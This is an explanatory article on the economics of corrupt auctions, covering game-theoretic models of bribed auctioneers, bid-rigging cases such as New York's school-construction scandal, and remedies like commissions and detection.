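# Corruption in auctions: how an auctioneer who sees the bids can favour a bidder

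## Auctions run by an agent: honest bidding and the ways to bend it

In an auction, several parties bid for an object or a contract, and the best price wins. The auction is corrupt when the person in charge of the bids bends the rules for one bidder, usually in exchange for a bribe. Economists study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They mostly want to know who ends up with the money and whether the object still goes to the bidder who can make the best use of it.

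This kind of corruption is possible only when the auctioneer is not the owner, as *Corruption in Procurement Auctions* (Lengwiler and Wolfstetter, 2006) points out. Owners who run their own sales can let a friend have the goods cheaply, but they are giving away their own money. In large auctions, the owner rarely acts as auctioneer. *Auctions and Corruption* (Lengwiler and Wolfstetter, 2000) gives two reasons for using an agent: the owner may not know how to run an auction, or may be a company or a nation, which has to act through somebody. The agent can be an auction house, an outside engineering firm or an official in a purchasing department.

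Such agents handle a great deal of money. According to the OECD's *Size of public procurement*, government purchases of goods and services came to 12.7% of GDP across OECD countries in 2023, up from 12.2% in 2019. In the mid-2000s the World Bank estimated that bribes in public procurement worldwide came to about $200 billion a year, though any figure for secret payments is rough.

The auctioneer does not own the proceeds. Suppose an official is selling a public building, the best bid is $10 million, and the official could quietly let the buyer have it for $9 million. The treasury would bear the whole $1 million loss. Since the official is on a fixed salary, even a modest bribe is attractive if the chance of getting caught is small. An owner can reduce this temptation by paying the auctioneer a share of the price. The big auction houses already earn commissions this way, and Lengwiler and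 Wolfstetter recommended in 2000 that governments do something similar.

An agent can spoil a sale without changing the price. In 1797 Goethe wanted to find out what his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* was worth to the publisher Vieweg. He left a sealed note with his lawyer, Böttiger, naming the lowest price he would take, and asked Vieweg to send Böttiger a bid. If the bid was at least that price, Vieweg would get the poem and pay Goethe's price rather than his own bid. Since the bid could not affect the price, Vieweg had every reason to bid what the poem was worth to him. But Böttiger opened the note and wrote to Vieweg that "you cannot offer less than 1000 Taler". According to Lengwiler and Wolfstetter (2010), in *Auctions and Corruption*, Vieweg then bid exactly Goethe's secret price, so Goethe never learned what the poem was worth to Vieweg.

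### How honest bidders bid

Three auction formats matter most here. In an ascending auction the price climbs in the open until one bidder remains. In a first-price auction the bidders hand in sealed bids, the highest wins, and the winner pays that bid. In a second-price auction the bids are also sealed and the highest also wins, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. (Dutch flower markets use a descending price that stops at the first taker, and bidders there face the same decision as in a first-price auction.)

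In the simplest theory, each bidder has a private value, meaning that only that bidder knows what the object is worth to them. Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, describes the alternative, an object such as an oil lease that is worth much the same to everyone, though each bidder has different information about its value. Most work on corruption starts from private values.

With private values, bidders in a second-price auction do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. Suppose a bidder values it at 0.8. Bidding 0.7 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 0.7 and 0.8, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 0.9 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 0.8 and 0.9, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the object is worth to them. In an ascending auction, the same bidder should stay in until the price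 reaches 0.8. In both auctions, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays roughly the second-highest value.

Bidding is harder in a first-price auction. Anyone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders bid less than their value, a practice called bid shading. How much they should shade depends on how they expect their rivals to bid. William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which founded auction theory, solved the case in which each bidder's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

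With two bidders, each bids half their value. To see why, suppose your value is v and your rival bids half of hers. Her bid is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, so a bid of b beats it with probability 2b. Winning earns you v − b, so your expected profit is 2b(v − b). This is zero at b = 0 and b = v, and highest halfway between, at b = v/2. Your best reply is therefore to bid half your value too. The same holds for her, so neither of you has a reason to change. With N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, so three bidders each bid two thirds and ten each bid nine tenths.

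When two bidders' values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the lower averages 1/3 and the higher 2/3. The bidder with the higher value always bids more and wins, so the average value created is 2/3. The seller receives half the higher value, which averages 1/3, and the bidders share the remaining third, 1/6 each. Giving the object away on a coin toss would create an average value of 1/2, so honest competition adds only 1/6. A corrupt scheme that destroys a few hundredths therefore loses a substantial part of that gain.

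A second-price auction also gives the seller 1/3, since the winner pays the lower of the two values. This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem. As Klemperer explains, if bidders are risk-neutral and draw their values independently from the same distribution, any two auctions bring in the same money on average, as long as the bidder with the highest value always wins and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing.

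In a procurement auction, firms compete to supply a buyer. Each firm has a private cost instead of a private value, and if only price counts, the lowest bid wins. Shading then means bidding more than the job costs.

The formats bring in equal revenue, but some give a corrupt auctioneer more opportunity than others. In an ascending auction everyone hears the bids, which leaves little room for a private arrangement. Sealed bids provide the secrecy such an arrangement needs, and they are hard to avoid for large projects, because a bid to build an airport is a document too long to call out in a room. In 1996 Singapore barred Siemens from public contracts for five years after finding that the company had bribed the chief executive of the public utility for information about rival bids on a power station.

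A sealed first-price auction is easier to corrupt than a sealed second-price auction because the winner and the auctioneer can split the gap between the top two bids. In a second-price auction the winner already pays the second bid, so the two of them alone have nothing to share. But Vickrey worried in 1961 that an agent selling for a government or a large corporation might not be "adequately motivated to serve the interests of his principal", and suggested publishing the final terms of every sale. He conceded that the top bidder and the agent could still pay off the second bidder and set the price at the third-highest bid.

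### Moving money and changing the winner

Two bidders in a first-price auction have values of 0.8 and 0.6. Bidding honestly, they offer 0.4 and 0.3. The auctioneer opens both envelopes in private and can choose between two deals, which Lengwiler and Wolfstetter analysed in 2010.

One is a price cut. The auctioneer goes to the high bidder and offers to replace the bid of 0.4 with 0.3, which still wins. That frees 0.1 for the two of them to split. The other is a match. The auctioneer goes to the low bidder, who values the object at 0.6, and offers to raise the bid of 0.3 to 0.4 and declare it the winner. The low bidder then gets something worth 0.6 for 0.4, and that 0.2 is available for splitting. If the partners divide their gains equally, the accounts look like this:

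| | Honest auction | Price cut | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller receives | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| High-value bidder gains | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Low-value bidder gains | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Auctioneer gains | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The price cut is a transfer in which the seller loses 0.1, the winner and the auctioneer gain 0.1 between them, and the object still goes to the bidder who values it most. The match causes a welfare loss, meaning value that nobody receives. The high-value bidder forgoes a profit of 0.4 and the two conspirators gain only 0.2, so 0.2 is lost. The seller loses nothing on these bids. An inspector who looked only at the price would find the honest figure of 0.4, although the losing bidder might wonder how a rival came to bid exactly the same amount. A greedy auctioneer would pick the match for this pair, since it gives the conspirators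 twice as much to share.

The same loss can arise when a buyer is hiring a contractor. Suppose one firm can do a job for 60 and quotes 80, while its rival would need 70. If the auctioneer lets the rival match the quote of 80, the rival wins and makes a profit of 10. The buyer pays 80 either way, but the job uses 10 more in labour and materials. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter state in their 2006 survey that the wrong firm can win whenever the favoured firm's cost lies between the lowest cost and the lowest quote, and that there is always a gap between these two because firms quote above cost.

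The models leave out resale. A wrongly chosen winner might sell the object to the bidder who wanted it more, which would recover some of the lost value, though this is easier to imagine with a painting than with a half-built tunnel. Transfers also involve some waste. A government that loses money to a price cut has to raise it elsewhere, and Vickrey noted that raising public funds costs money and distorts other choices. If the conspirators go to prison, their punishment is a further loss that benefits nobody directly. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter, who answered "Maybe" when asked whether corruption harms efficiency, count it as a welfare loss in their 2000 paper.

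### The main channels

Ways of bending an auction differ mostly in when the auctioneer steps in. In a post-bid price cut, the auctioneer opens all the bids and then lets the winner lower its bid to the runner-up's. In procurement, where the lowest bid wins, the winner instead raises its bid, as in a scheme that officials ran on school-construction contracts in New York. Selective readjustment is a looser arrangement in which the auctioneer lets one chosen bidder change a bid already submitted. In a last look, or right of first refusal, the favoured bidder can see the best rival bid and win by matching it.

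Corruption can also occur without anyone altering a bid. When a buyer scores offers on both price and quality, a bribed evaluator can inflate the quality score of the firm that paid. Bidders can collude on who will win and at what price, and the auctioneer can help by coordinating their bids before they submit them. After the award, the parties can renegotiate the price or the terms. Arozamena, Ganuza and Weinschelbaum (2025), in *Corruption and Renegotiation in Procurement*, study a firm that bribes the official who monitors the contract, in return for better treatment if the contract is renegotiated.

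### Why honest bids are the wrong yardstick

The table above assumes that bidders bid as they would in an honest auction, but those who know the auctioneer can be bribed will not keep bidding half their value.

Comparing the original winning bid with the final price can badly overstate what the seller loses to a price cut. In an extreme case, the auctioneer always lets the winner pay the runner-up's bid, asks nothing for the favour, and runs no risk of getting caught. The auction is still officially first-price, but everybody knows that the winner will pay the second-highest bid, so both bidders bid their full values, as in a second-price auction. If those values are 0.8 and 0.6, the winner pays 0.6, and an investigator who compared the winning bid with the final price would report that the seller had lost 0.2. Yet the seller's average revenue is 1/3, exactly as in an honest auction, and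 with these two values the seller receives more than the 0.4 an honest auction would bring.

When the auctioneer demands a bribe, bids still rise above the honest level, but not all the way to full value. Bidders compete harder for the chance to win at a low price, and Lengwiler and Wolfstetter proved in 2000 that their average profit is the same as under honest rules. The auctioneer's whole gain comes from the seller, whose loss equals the bribes. That loss is smaller than the gap between the opened bid and the final price.

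Corruption can also move bids in other directions. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions on the Ethereum blockchain whose operators can exploit the bids they receive. It draws the lesson from earlier research that the effects of corruption are "equilibrium effects, not merely transfers". Expected corruption can help bidders collude without an explicit agreement, change how honest bidders bid, and affect who takes part. For example, a contractor who suspects that a rival has a last look must choose a price knowing that a good one may be copied, and may decide that the bid is not worth the cost of preparing.

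## 1975 to 1991: bribery as a second auction, and the first biased evaluator

Susan Rose-Ackerman's *The Economics of Corruption* (1975) was an early formal treatment of bribery in government contracting. She argued that bribes send contracts to the wrong firms and raise what the government pays. According to Burguet and Che's *Competitive procurement with corruption* (2004), the wrong firm wins in her model for two reasons. Some firms are more reluctant to bribe than others, so an unscrupulous firm can beat a more efficient one. The government's preferences are also vague, so the official can justify choosing whichever firm pays the bribe.

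The first assumption soon had a counterpart in law. More than 450 American companies had made questionable payments abroad in the early 1970s, totalling over $400 million, and in 1977 Congress banned foreign bribery and stopped firms deducting such bribes from their taxes. Many other countries still allowed the deduction. Suppose a contract pays 1, an American firm can do the job for 0.2 and a foreign rival for 0.4, and both pay a third of their profits in tax. The American firm can pay at most 0.53 in bribes, which is its profit of 0.8 after tax. The foreign firm deducts its bribe, so it can pay up to 0.6. If the official makes them compete on bribes, the foreign firm wins and the job costs 0.2 more than necessary. The US Department of Commerce calculated that American firms lost nearly 100 foreign contracts, worth $45 billion, to bribery by competitors in 1994 and 1995.

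### When bribing works like bidding

In the 1960s some political scientists defended corruption in developing countries, partly by arguing that competition among bribers would steer contracts to the most efficient firm. Beck and Maher gave this idea a mathematical basis in *A Comparison of Bribery and Bidding in Thin Markets* (1986), and Lien strengthened their result in *A Note on Competitive Bribery Games* (1986).

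In their game, an official awards a contract at a fixed price to the firm that offers the largest bribe, and returns the losers' money. Each firm knows its own cost and believes that its rivals' costs come from the same distribution. Its margin, the price minus its cost, corresponds to a bidder's private value in an ordinary first-price auction. Under Lien's formula, each firm offers a bribe equal to the average of its strongest rival's margin, counting only the cases where that margin is below its own.

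If the price is 1 and two firms' costs are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, each firm offers a bribe of half its margin, just as Vickrey's two bidders each bid half their value. With costs of 0.2 and 0.6, the margins are 0.8 and 0.4 and the bribes are 0.4 and 0.2. In an honest procurement auction, the same firms would quote 0.6 and 0.8, each adding half its margin to its cost.

| | Honest auction | Bribery at a fixed price |
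|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Winner's cost | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Winner keeps | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Official receives | 0 | 0.4 |

The cheaper firm wins either way and makes the same profit. For any pair of costs, the buyer's loss equals the bribe. On average the cheaper firm's cost is 1/3, so the official expects a bribe of 1/3 and the buyer pays 1 instead of an expected 2/3.

Under bribery, adding firms doesn't help the buyer. With nine firms, an honest auction would bring the average price down to 0.2, but with bribery the buyer still pays 1 and the official collects the 0.8 difference.

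Lien addressed a gap in the earlier result. Beck and Maher had found an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) where all firms use the same bribing rule. If there were other equilibria in which firms used different rules, a high-cost firm might sometimes offer a larger bribe than a low-cost one. Lien proved that there are none, but one step of the proof is shaky because it assumes that firms would refuse any arrangement that gave them unequal expected profits, which the definition of an equilibrium does not require. With two firms, the conclusion holds without that step. Lien had already shown that two bribing rules cannot meet again once they separate. They must meet at the largest bribe, because no firm would pay more than the most its rival might offer, so they never separate.

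The result also holds if the official keeps the losing firms' bribes too, an arrangement Lien thought was more common in the literature. Firms then offer less, since they may pay and still lose. In the example, the firm with a margin of 0.8 offers 0.32 rather than 0.4, but the lower-cost firm still wins and the official still expects to collect 1/3.

### What the equivalence needs

This assumes that every firm has access to the official. If only one of the two firms does, it wins with a token bribe whatever its cost. The average cost of the job rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which eliminates the gain from competition.

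Access is often unequal in practice. Lambsdorff (2001), in *How Corruption in Government Affects Public Welfare*, notes that the winner may be the best connected firm or the least scrupulous one. He describes Chinese bridges that had to be demolished shortly after completion. A local Communist Party official had taken $12,000 in bribes over the work, and the contractor was the official's former classmate.

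In *To Bribe or Not* (2021), small companies face more pressure to bribe than large ones, perhaps because they need the contract to survive or have less bargaining power with the intermediary. UCLA Anderson Review reports on a model in which a large firm with lower costs has little reason to expose a small rival that bribes, even when the large firm loses the contract, because it benefits from the corruption. It probably benefits because a firm that has to pay a bribe must recover the money in its price, which makes it a weaker competitor.

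A firm that refuses to bribe might as well be barred from bribing, so unequal scruples have the same effect as unequal access. Lien showed that even when every firm is willing to bribe, they can all follow the same bribing rule only if their costs come from the same distribution. If one firm is known to usually have lower costs than the other, the firm with the lower cost for a particular contract may not win. The same is true of an honest first-price auction, so bribing still works like bidding here.

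The price has to stay fixed as well. If the official can also raise it, the firm and the official can both gain at the buyer's expense, which is Rose-Ackerman's inflated cost. Burguet and Che cite an Italian judge's figures for subway construction, which cost $227 million per kilometre in 1991 and $97 million after the anti-corruption trials of the 1990s. The comparison is crude, because other things surely changed too, but these prices are far from fixed. A buyer who expects bribery could set a lower price in advance, but might then find no supplier. If the buyer in the example offered only 2/3, the average honest price, both firms' costs would exceed that one time in nine.

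Finally, the equivalence holds only if quality is fixed. Suppose one firm would spend 0.3 to do the job properly, and another would need 0.4 but is prepared to skimp and spend 0.1. The second firm has a margin of 0.9 against 0.7, so it can afford the larger bribe and win the contract. Lambsdorff mentions a dozen villages in Java where schools built with World Bank money were crumbling within months of completion, and a road from Nairobi to Mombasa that heavy rain destroyed soon after its repair because the tar was too thin.

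### An evaluator who judges quality

For many contracts, nobody can fix quality in advance, so someone has to judge it. *Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1989, journal article 1991) was the first paper in this line of work to analyse an evaluator who might lie about quality. One of its examples was the American electricity industry, where many states had made utilities buy power through competitive bidding. The utilities scored offers by published weights, but the weights differed widely. Virginia Power gave 70% to economic factors, while Boston Edison gave 25% to price. Each utility also made its own judgement of matters such as a seller's reputation and risk of bankruptcy.

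In the model, a buyer must choose between two firms, one of which would do a better job. The buyer cannot tell which, and cannot write quality into the contract. The buyer sees the final bill, but not how efficient each firm is or how hard its managers work to cut costs. An evaluator sometimes learns which firm is better.

Suppose first that the evaluator is honest, that everyone knows whether each firm's cost is 60 or 80, and that each dollar of public money costs society $1.30 to raise. The buyer should then choose a higher-quality firm that costs 80 over a lower-quality one that costs 60 only if the difference in quality is worth more than 1.3 × 20 = 26.

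The required quality advantage is larger when only the firms know their own costs. A firm with a cost of 60 can claim 80 and keep the difference, so to get the truth the buyer must let it earn as much by reporting 60. This costs the buyer more the more often firms that claim 80 win. In the simplest version, where the buyer pays a fixed price and each cost is equally likely, the extra is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so a quality advantage must exceed 32 to outweigh the higher cost. When the buyer can also see the final bill, it offers high-cost firms a smaller reward for cutting costs, which makes the lie less profitable but gives those firms less reason to economise.

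These profits give firms a reason to bribe. Suppose the better firm's quality is worth 30 more, so cost decides the winner and quality only breaks ties. A firm with a cost of 60 expects a profit of 10 if the evaluator names it as the better firm, 5 if the evaluator reports nothing and the buyer tosses a coin when costs are equal, and 0 if the evaluator names its rival.

How much the buyer can still learn depends on whether the evaluator has to prove the report. If it is only an opinion, which Laffont and Tirole call soft information, it is worthless to the buyer. Neither the evaluator nor the firms care about quality for its own sake, so any deal they would accept when the first firm is better, they would also accept when the second is. The best the buyer can do is ignore the report and treat the firms alike. In the example, costs are equal half the time, and a coin toss then picks the worse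 firm half the time. Compared with having an honest evaluator who always knows the better firm, the buyer loses 30 on one contract in four, or 7.5 on average.

Laffont and Tirole call this an extreme case. If the evaluator cares about the result, as a government does when it buys for its own use, even an unprovable opinion can be informative.

Hard information is evidence that the buyer can check. The evaluator can hide it but not forge it. Suppose the evaluator can collude with only one firm, such as a national supplier competing against a foreign one. In most European Community countries, over 95% of government contracts went to domestic firms, and the Commission was trying to change this. Laffont and Tirole propose favouring the other firm, so that the foreign firm wins if the evaluator produces no evidence and costs are equal.

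The reason is that the domestic firm now expects to gain nothing whether or not evidence of the foreign firm's quality appears. With a coin toss, it would pay up to 5 to have that evidence hidden. The evaluator is still willing to produce any evidence that favours the domestic firm. The buyer loses nothing under the new rule either, since without evidence each firm is equally likely to be the better one.

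This result depends on ties, which are common when there are only two possible costs. If costs could take any value, ties would almost never happen, and Laffont and Tirole concede that breaking them in the outsider's favour would apparently no longer be enough.

### What the buyer gives up

Bribery is harder to prevent when the evaluator can collude with either firm, because favouring one leaves the other free to pay for silence. The buyer can reward the evaluator for reporting the evidence, by at least as much as a firm could pay to hide it. If a firm must spend 1.25 to give the evaluator a secret bribe worth 1, a firm that would gain 5 from silence can offer at most 4, so a reward of 4 is enough. Laffont and Tirole find this reward worth paying when the difference in quality is large. When the difference is small, the buyer does better to save the money and reduce what a bribe can achieve.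 The buyer does this by letting the worse firm win some ties and giving expensive firms weaker incentives to cut costs, and in the limit by ignoring quality altogether.

Fear of favouritism therefore pushes buyers towards price, which is hard to misreport, even when they care about quality. In the French *adjudication*, for example, the lowest bidder won regardless of quality. In another French procedure, the *appel d'offres*, a committee picked the bidder it preferred and did not have to explain its choice. The US Air Force split the work among a board that rated the bids, a separate authority that chose the winner and a council that checked the process. This makes an evaluator harder to bribe, but it requires paying several expert bodies and fails if they collude.

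Two assumptions limit how widely these results apply. Laffont and Tirole looked for rules under which nobody pays a bribe, an aim they did not fully defend in the case where either firm can bribe. Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016), in *The microeconomics of corruption*, review later work on similar models and report that tolerating some bribery can be cheaper, for instance when the buyer does not know which officials are corruptible. Laffont and Tirole also fixed in advance who can collude with whom, whereas Burguet and Che later let firms compete for the evaluator's favour. A fixed favourite still fairly describes a government and its national supplier, and *Auctions vs. Negotiations*, a later paper on favouritism, keeps the assumption because it resembles many real purchases.

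Losing firms can also police the evaluator, since they often know more than an auditor would. In 1984 Congress gave them the right to protest to the General Accounting Office, and they filed more than 3,000 protests a year. Many then accepted large payments from the winning bidder to drop their protests.

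## 1993 to 2006: cutting the winner's price after the bids are opened

New York City's School Construction Authority was created in 1989 with $4.3 billion to spend on school buildings over five years. That year, a state task force reported that corruption and racketeering had dominated the city's construction industry for a century. Thacher (1995), in *Combatting Corruption and Racketeering*, describes how the agency's trustees hired him away from a strike force to set up an anti-corruption office inside the agency.

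The agency still had its first scandal within four years. A worker bribed by a contractor would open the bids in public, leaving that contractor's envelope for last. Knowing the other bids, the worker could then read out a false figure for the contractor, just below the lowest rival bid. *Corruption in Auctions* (van Beek, Brokkelkamp and Schäfer, 2021) quotes a newspaper account in which an investigator called the scheme "nervy".

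In April 1993 the authorities arrested two of the agency's employees and 11 representatives of seven contracting firms. The charges covered $6 million in rigged bids and $140,000 in bribes, a little over 2% of the value of the work. According to *Bids Allowed By Contractor In Plea Accord* (Raab, 1993), the case grew partly out of a tax investigation. A contractor seeking a lighter sentence offered to expose the bid-rigging and secretly recorded the two employees. One of the employees then agreed to work undercover against other contractors. In *A Test for Collusion between a Bidder and an Auctioneer in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Ingraham later found suspicious patterns in the bids that a second auctioneer had handled, so the scheme may have been wider than the charges.

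### Magic numbers

This trick is called magic number cheating because the winning bid is just below the lowest losing one. Wolfram's online demonstration *Magic Number Bidding* describes the classic version. The favoured firm tells the auctioneer the lowest price at which it would still make money, say 70, instead of choosing a bid without knowing the others. If the other firms bid 80, 85 and 90, the auctioneer opens the favoured firm's envelope last and announces 79. If one of them bids 65, the auctioneer announces a price above 65, so the favoured firm doesn't win a contract that would lose it money.

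If the favoured firm's real bid was already the lowest, the false figure only raises the price. Otherwise it takes the contract away from another firm. In the first economic models, corruption only raises the price, because the auctioneer has no favourite beforehand and offers the deal to whoever has won.

A case from Berlin also prompted this work. In 1999 investigators found that the construction company Hochtief, which had won the tender for the city's new airport, had illegally obtained the application documents of a rival, IVG. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter report that Hochtief was then able to change its bid, and that the authorities reopened the tender. The case fits the models less well because it seems to involve an advantage for one chosen firm rather than a favour to whichever firm won.

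### A price between the first and second bids

Lengwiler and Wolfstetter (2000) and Menezes and Monteiro, in *Corruption and auctions* (2006), analysed the price cut in a sealed first-price auction. The auctioneer lets the highest bidder pay only the second-highest bid and takes a share γ of the saving in return. The price cannot go below the second-highest bid, because the auctioneer has to publish the price and the runner-up would notice.

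If the two highest bids are b₁ and b₂, the winner pays b₂ to the seller and γ(b₁ − b₂) to the auctioneer. The total is

γb₁ + (1 − γ)b₂.

Bidders therefore face, in effect, a hybrid of the two sealed-bid formats. If the auctioneer takes the whole saving (γ = 1), the winner pays b₁, as in a first-price auction. If the auctioneer takes nothing (γ = 0), the winner pays b₂, as in a second-price auction. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter acknowledge that economists had already solved this hybrid auction in the 1980s without considering corruption.

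To find the equilibrium, suppose that each of n bidders has a value equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that your rivals all bid the same fraction of their values. Your value is v, and you consider raising your bid b by a tiny amount ε.

If you would have won anyway, raising your bid by ε makes you pay γε more, because only a share γ of your own bid counts towards the price.

The raise also makes you win more often. Your chance of beating one rival is proportional to b, so your chance of beating all n − 1 of them is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹. Raising b by ε increases that chance by a fraction (n − 1)ε/b. When you win only because of the raise, the best rival has bid almost exactly what you have, so there is no saving to split. You pay b and gain v − b.

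At the best bid the cost and the benefit balance:

(n − 1)(v − b)/b = γ, which gives b = (n − 1)v/(n − 1 + γ).

This is the first-order condition, the requirement that a small change in the bid neither helps nor hurts. Your best reply is a fixed fraction of your value that doesn't depend on the fraction your rivals use, so if everyone bids that fraction, nobody has a reason to change. With γ = 1 the formula gives Vickrey's (n − 1)/n, and with γ = 0 everyone bids their full value.

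The same balance holds when values are not evenly distributed. If G(v) is the chance that every rival's value is below v, and β(v) is the equilibrium bid, then (v − β(v))G′(v) = γβ′(v)G(v). The left side is the gain from winning slightly more often, and the right side is the cost of paying slightly more.

### Who pays the bribe

With two bidders and an auctioneer who takes half the saving, each bidder offers 2v/3 instead of v/2. The lower of the two values averages 1/3, so the seller receives 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 on average, compared with 1/3 in an honest auction. The two bids differ by 2/9 on average, and the auctioneer takes half of that, 1/9. The bidders' combined profit averages 1/3, the same as in an honest auction.

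The object still goes to the bidder with the higher value, and the seller loses 1/9, which equals the bribe. This loss is half the average gap between the opened bids and the final prices. In general, the seller's true loss is γ times this gap.

In the New York scheme, the buyer wanted a low price, so the winner raised its quote instead of cutting it. The two firms in the previous section's bribery example have costs of 0.2 and 0.6. If they expect the winner to raise its quote to the runner-up's and give the official half the increase, they quote about 0.47 and 0.73 instead of 0.6 and 0.8.

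| | Honest auction | Winner's quote raised, γ = 1/2 | Bribery at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Winner's cost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Winner keeps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Official receives | 0 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

When the official can only move the price to the next quote, competition still protects the buyer to some extent, whereas under bribery at a fixed price extra firms did not help the buyer. With n bidders, a seller loses a fraction γ/(n − 1 + γ) of revenue. If γ = 1/2, the loss is a third with two bidders, 11% with five and 5% with ten.

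The bidders' profits stay the same whether or not values are evenly distributed. Suppose your value rises by a small amount and you leave your bid alone. You gain that amount every time you win, so your expected profit grows with your value at a rate equal to your chance of winning. That chance is the same in the honest and the corrupt auction, because the highest value wins in both. A bidder with a value of zero earns nothing in either, so the profits match at every value. For example, with two bidders and values evenly distributed between 0 and 1, someone with a value of 0.8 expects a profit of 0.32 in both auctions.

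On average, the winner gains nothing from accepting these offers compared with an auction where nobody makes them, but a bidder who refuses them earns less. Suppose one of two bidders rejects the deal on principle, while the other expects the usual arrangement and bids 2/3 of their value. The honest bidder has to pay her own bid in full, so she does best to bid half her value. She wins less often than she would in an honest auction, and her expected profit falls by a quarter.

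The rival then wins the object even when he values it less than the honest bidder does, as long as his value is more than three quarters of hers. The average loss is small, about 0.01, and it arises because one bidder is honest in a market where others are not. The result that the price cut causes no waste therefore depends on every bidder being equally willing to take it.

Bidders must also know the auctioneer's share in advance. An auctioneer known for taking half the saving could demand nearly all of it once the bids were in, and a winner who had bid 2v/3 would still be better off agreeing than paying the full bid. The models rule this out by fixing γ. Over many auctions, bidders would presumably learn the true share and lower their bids.

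### Other ways to charge

The auctioneer can ask for a fixed sum instead of a percentage. Menezes and Monteiro show that the best bidder still wins, but that the auctioneer's income and the seller's revenue depend on how the auctioneer charges.

Suppose there are two bidders and the bribe is 0.3. The winner pays it only if the gap between the bids is larger than 0.3. A bidder with a value under 0.6 bids less than 0.3, so they could never use the deal and bid half their value as usual. Bidders with higher values bid more than half, up to about 0.58 for a bidder with a value of 1. The winner pays the bribe in about one auction in five, so the auctioneer gets an average of 0.06 per auction, compared with 0.11 from taking half of every saving. The seller again loses what the auctioneer gains.

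Menezes and Monteiro also worked out the bribe scheme that pays the auctioneer best. In the two-bidder example, no such scheme can bring in more than 1/6 on average, as long as the bidder with the higher value wins. Under that condition, a winner with value v pays v/2 on average, including the bribe. Nobody accepts a deal that costs more than their own bid, so a bidder with value v bids at least v/2. The seller receives at least the lower bid, which therefore averages at least 1/6. Since the seller and the auctioneer together collect 1/3 on average, the auctioneer can get at most 1/6. The auctioneer reaches this limit by taking the winner's whole saving as a bribe, though in practice the winner would need to keep a small part of it as a reason to agree.

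A price that always matches the runner-up's bid looks suspicious, so the auctioneer might prefer to leave the official price somewhat higher. Van Beek and colleagues consider this case. Suppose the official price is a quarter of the way up from the runner-up's bid to the winner's, and the auctioneer takes a third of the price cut as a bribe. The winner then saves half the gap between the two bids, as with γ = 1/2, so bidders behave exactly as before. But the seller now receives 0.28 on average instead of 0.22, and the bribe falls by about half, from 0.11 to 0.06.

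### The risk of getting caught

Lengwiler and Wolfstetter add a chance δ that somebody discovers the deal. If that happens, the winner must pay the original bid after all, and the winner and the auctioneer suffer penalties with a combined cost of P. The deal is worth making only if

(1 − δ)(b₁ − b₂) > δP.

With two bidders, a 10% chance of detection and combined penalties of 2 (twice the object's highest possible value), a price cut is worthwhile only if the gap between the bids exceeds 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Bidders with values below 0.44 would bid less than 0.22 in an honest auction, so they can never benefit from a price cut and still bid half their value. Those with higher values bid more than half their value.

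At a 20% chance of detection the scheme disappears. Even with the largest possible gap between honest bids, 0.5, the expected saving of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 only equals the expected penalty of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Moderate monitoring can therefore stop this kind of corruption completely if the punishment is heavy enough.

When monitoring is too weak to stop the corruption and the penalty is prison, the seller loses more than the bribe. Bidders earn the same average profit as in an honest auction, so they must bid less to make up for the winner's expected punishment. The auctioneer, who takes part only for a gain, must also be compensated for the risk of punishment. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter conclude that the seller bears the whole expected cost of punishment.

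Alternatively, the seller can pay the auctioneer a commission. Its size depends on how far the chance of detection falls short of the level that would stop corruption without a commission. If it is 20% short, a 20% commission is enough. The seller can charge the auctioneer a flat fee equal to the expected commission, so on average the scheme costs the seller nothing.

In the example, where the chance of detection is half of what it should be, the formula gives a share of 50%. The auctioneer would have to pay the seller about 1/6 up front in return for half of a price that averages 1/3. With no chance of detection the share rises to 100%, so the auctioneer would have to buy the right to the whole price. An auction house could perhaps manage the 50% share, since Lengwiler and Wolfstetter calculated that Sotheby's was keeping between 12% and 37% of what buyers paid. A city official cannot put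 up half the price of a school, so public buyers can use this remedy mainly where enforcement is already strong enough for a small share to suffice.

In *Contracts to Prevent Corruption in Auctions*, Knyazev and Pivard (2026) study a bidder who bribes the auctioneer to see the rival bids before choosing his own. They find that the seller often benefits from tying the auctioneer's pay to revenue in a way that makes the bribe unattractive, even where legal safeguards are weak.

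### Second-price auctions

To rig a second-price auction, the auctioneer and the winner need the runner-up's help, a loophole that worried Vickrey. The runner-up withdraws, so the winner pays the third-highest bid instead of the second-highest, and the three split the difference.

With three or more bidders, Lengwiler and Wolfstetter again find that bidders bid differently in the hope of a share, their average profits do not change, and the auctioneer gains at the seller's expense. The argument also depends, as before, on a bidder with a value of zero, who never comes second and so never receives a bribe.

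With only two bidders that argument fails, because the bidder with the lower value is always the runner-up, and the price drops to zero if that bidder withdraws. In the extreme case where the runner-up keeps the entire saving and nobody risks punishment, a bidder with value v bids 1/6 + v/3 in equilibrium when values are evenly distributed. A bidder who places no value on the object bids 1/6, always loses, and collects 1/6 for withdrawing. The object still goes to the bidder who values it more, but the seller gets nothing and the bidders share the whole value, which averages 2/3.

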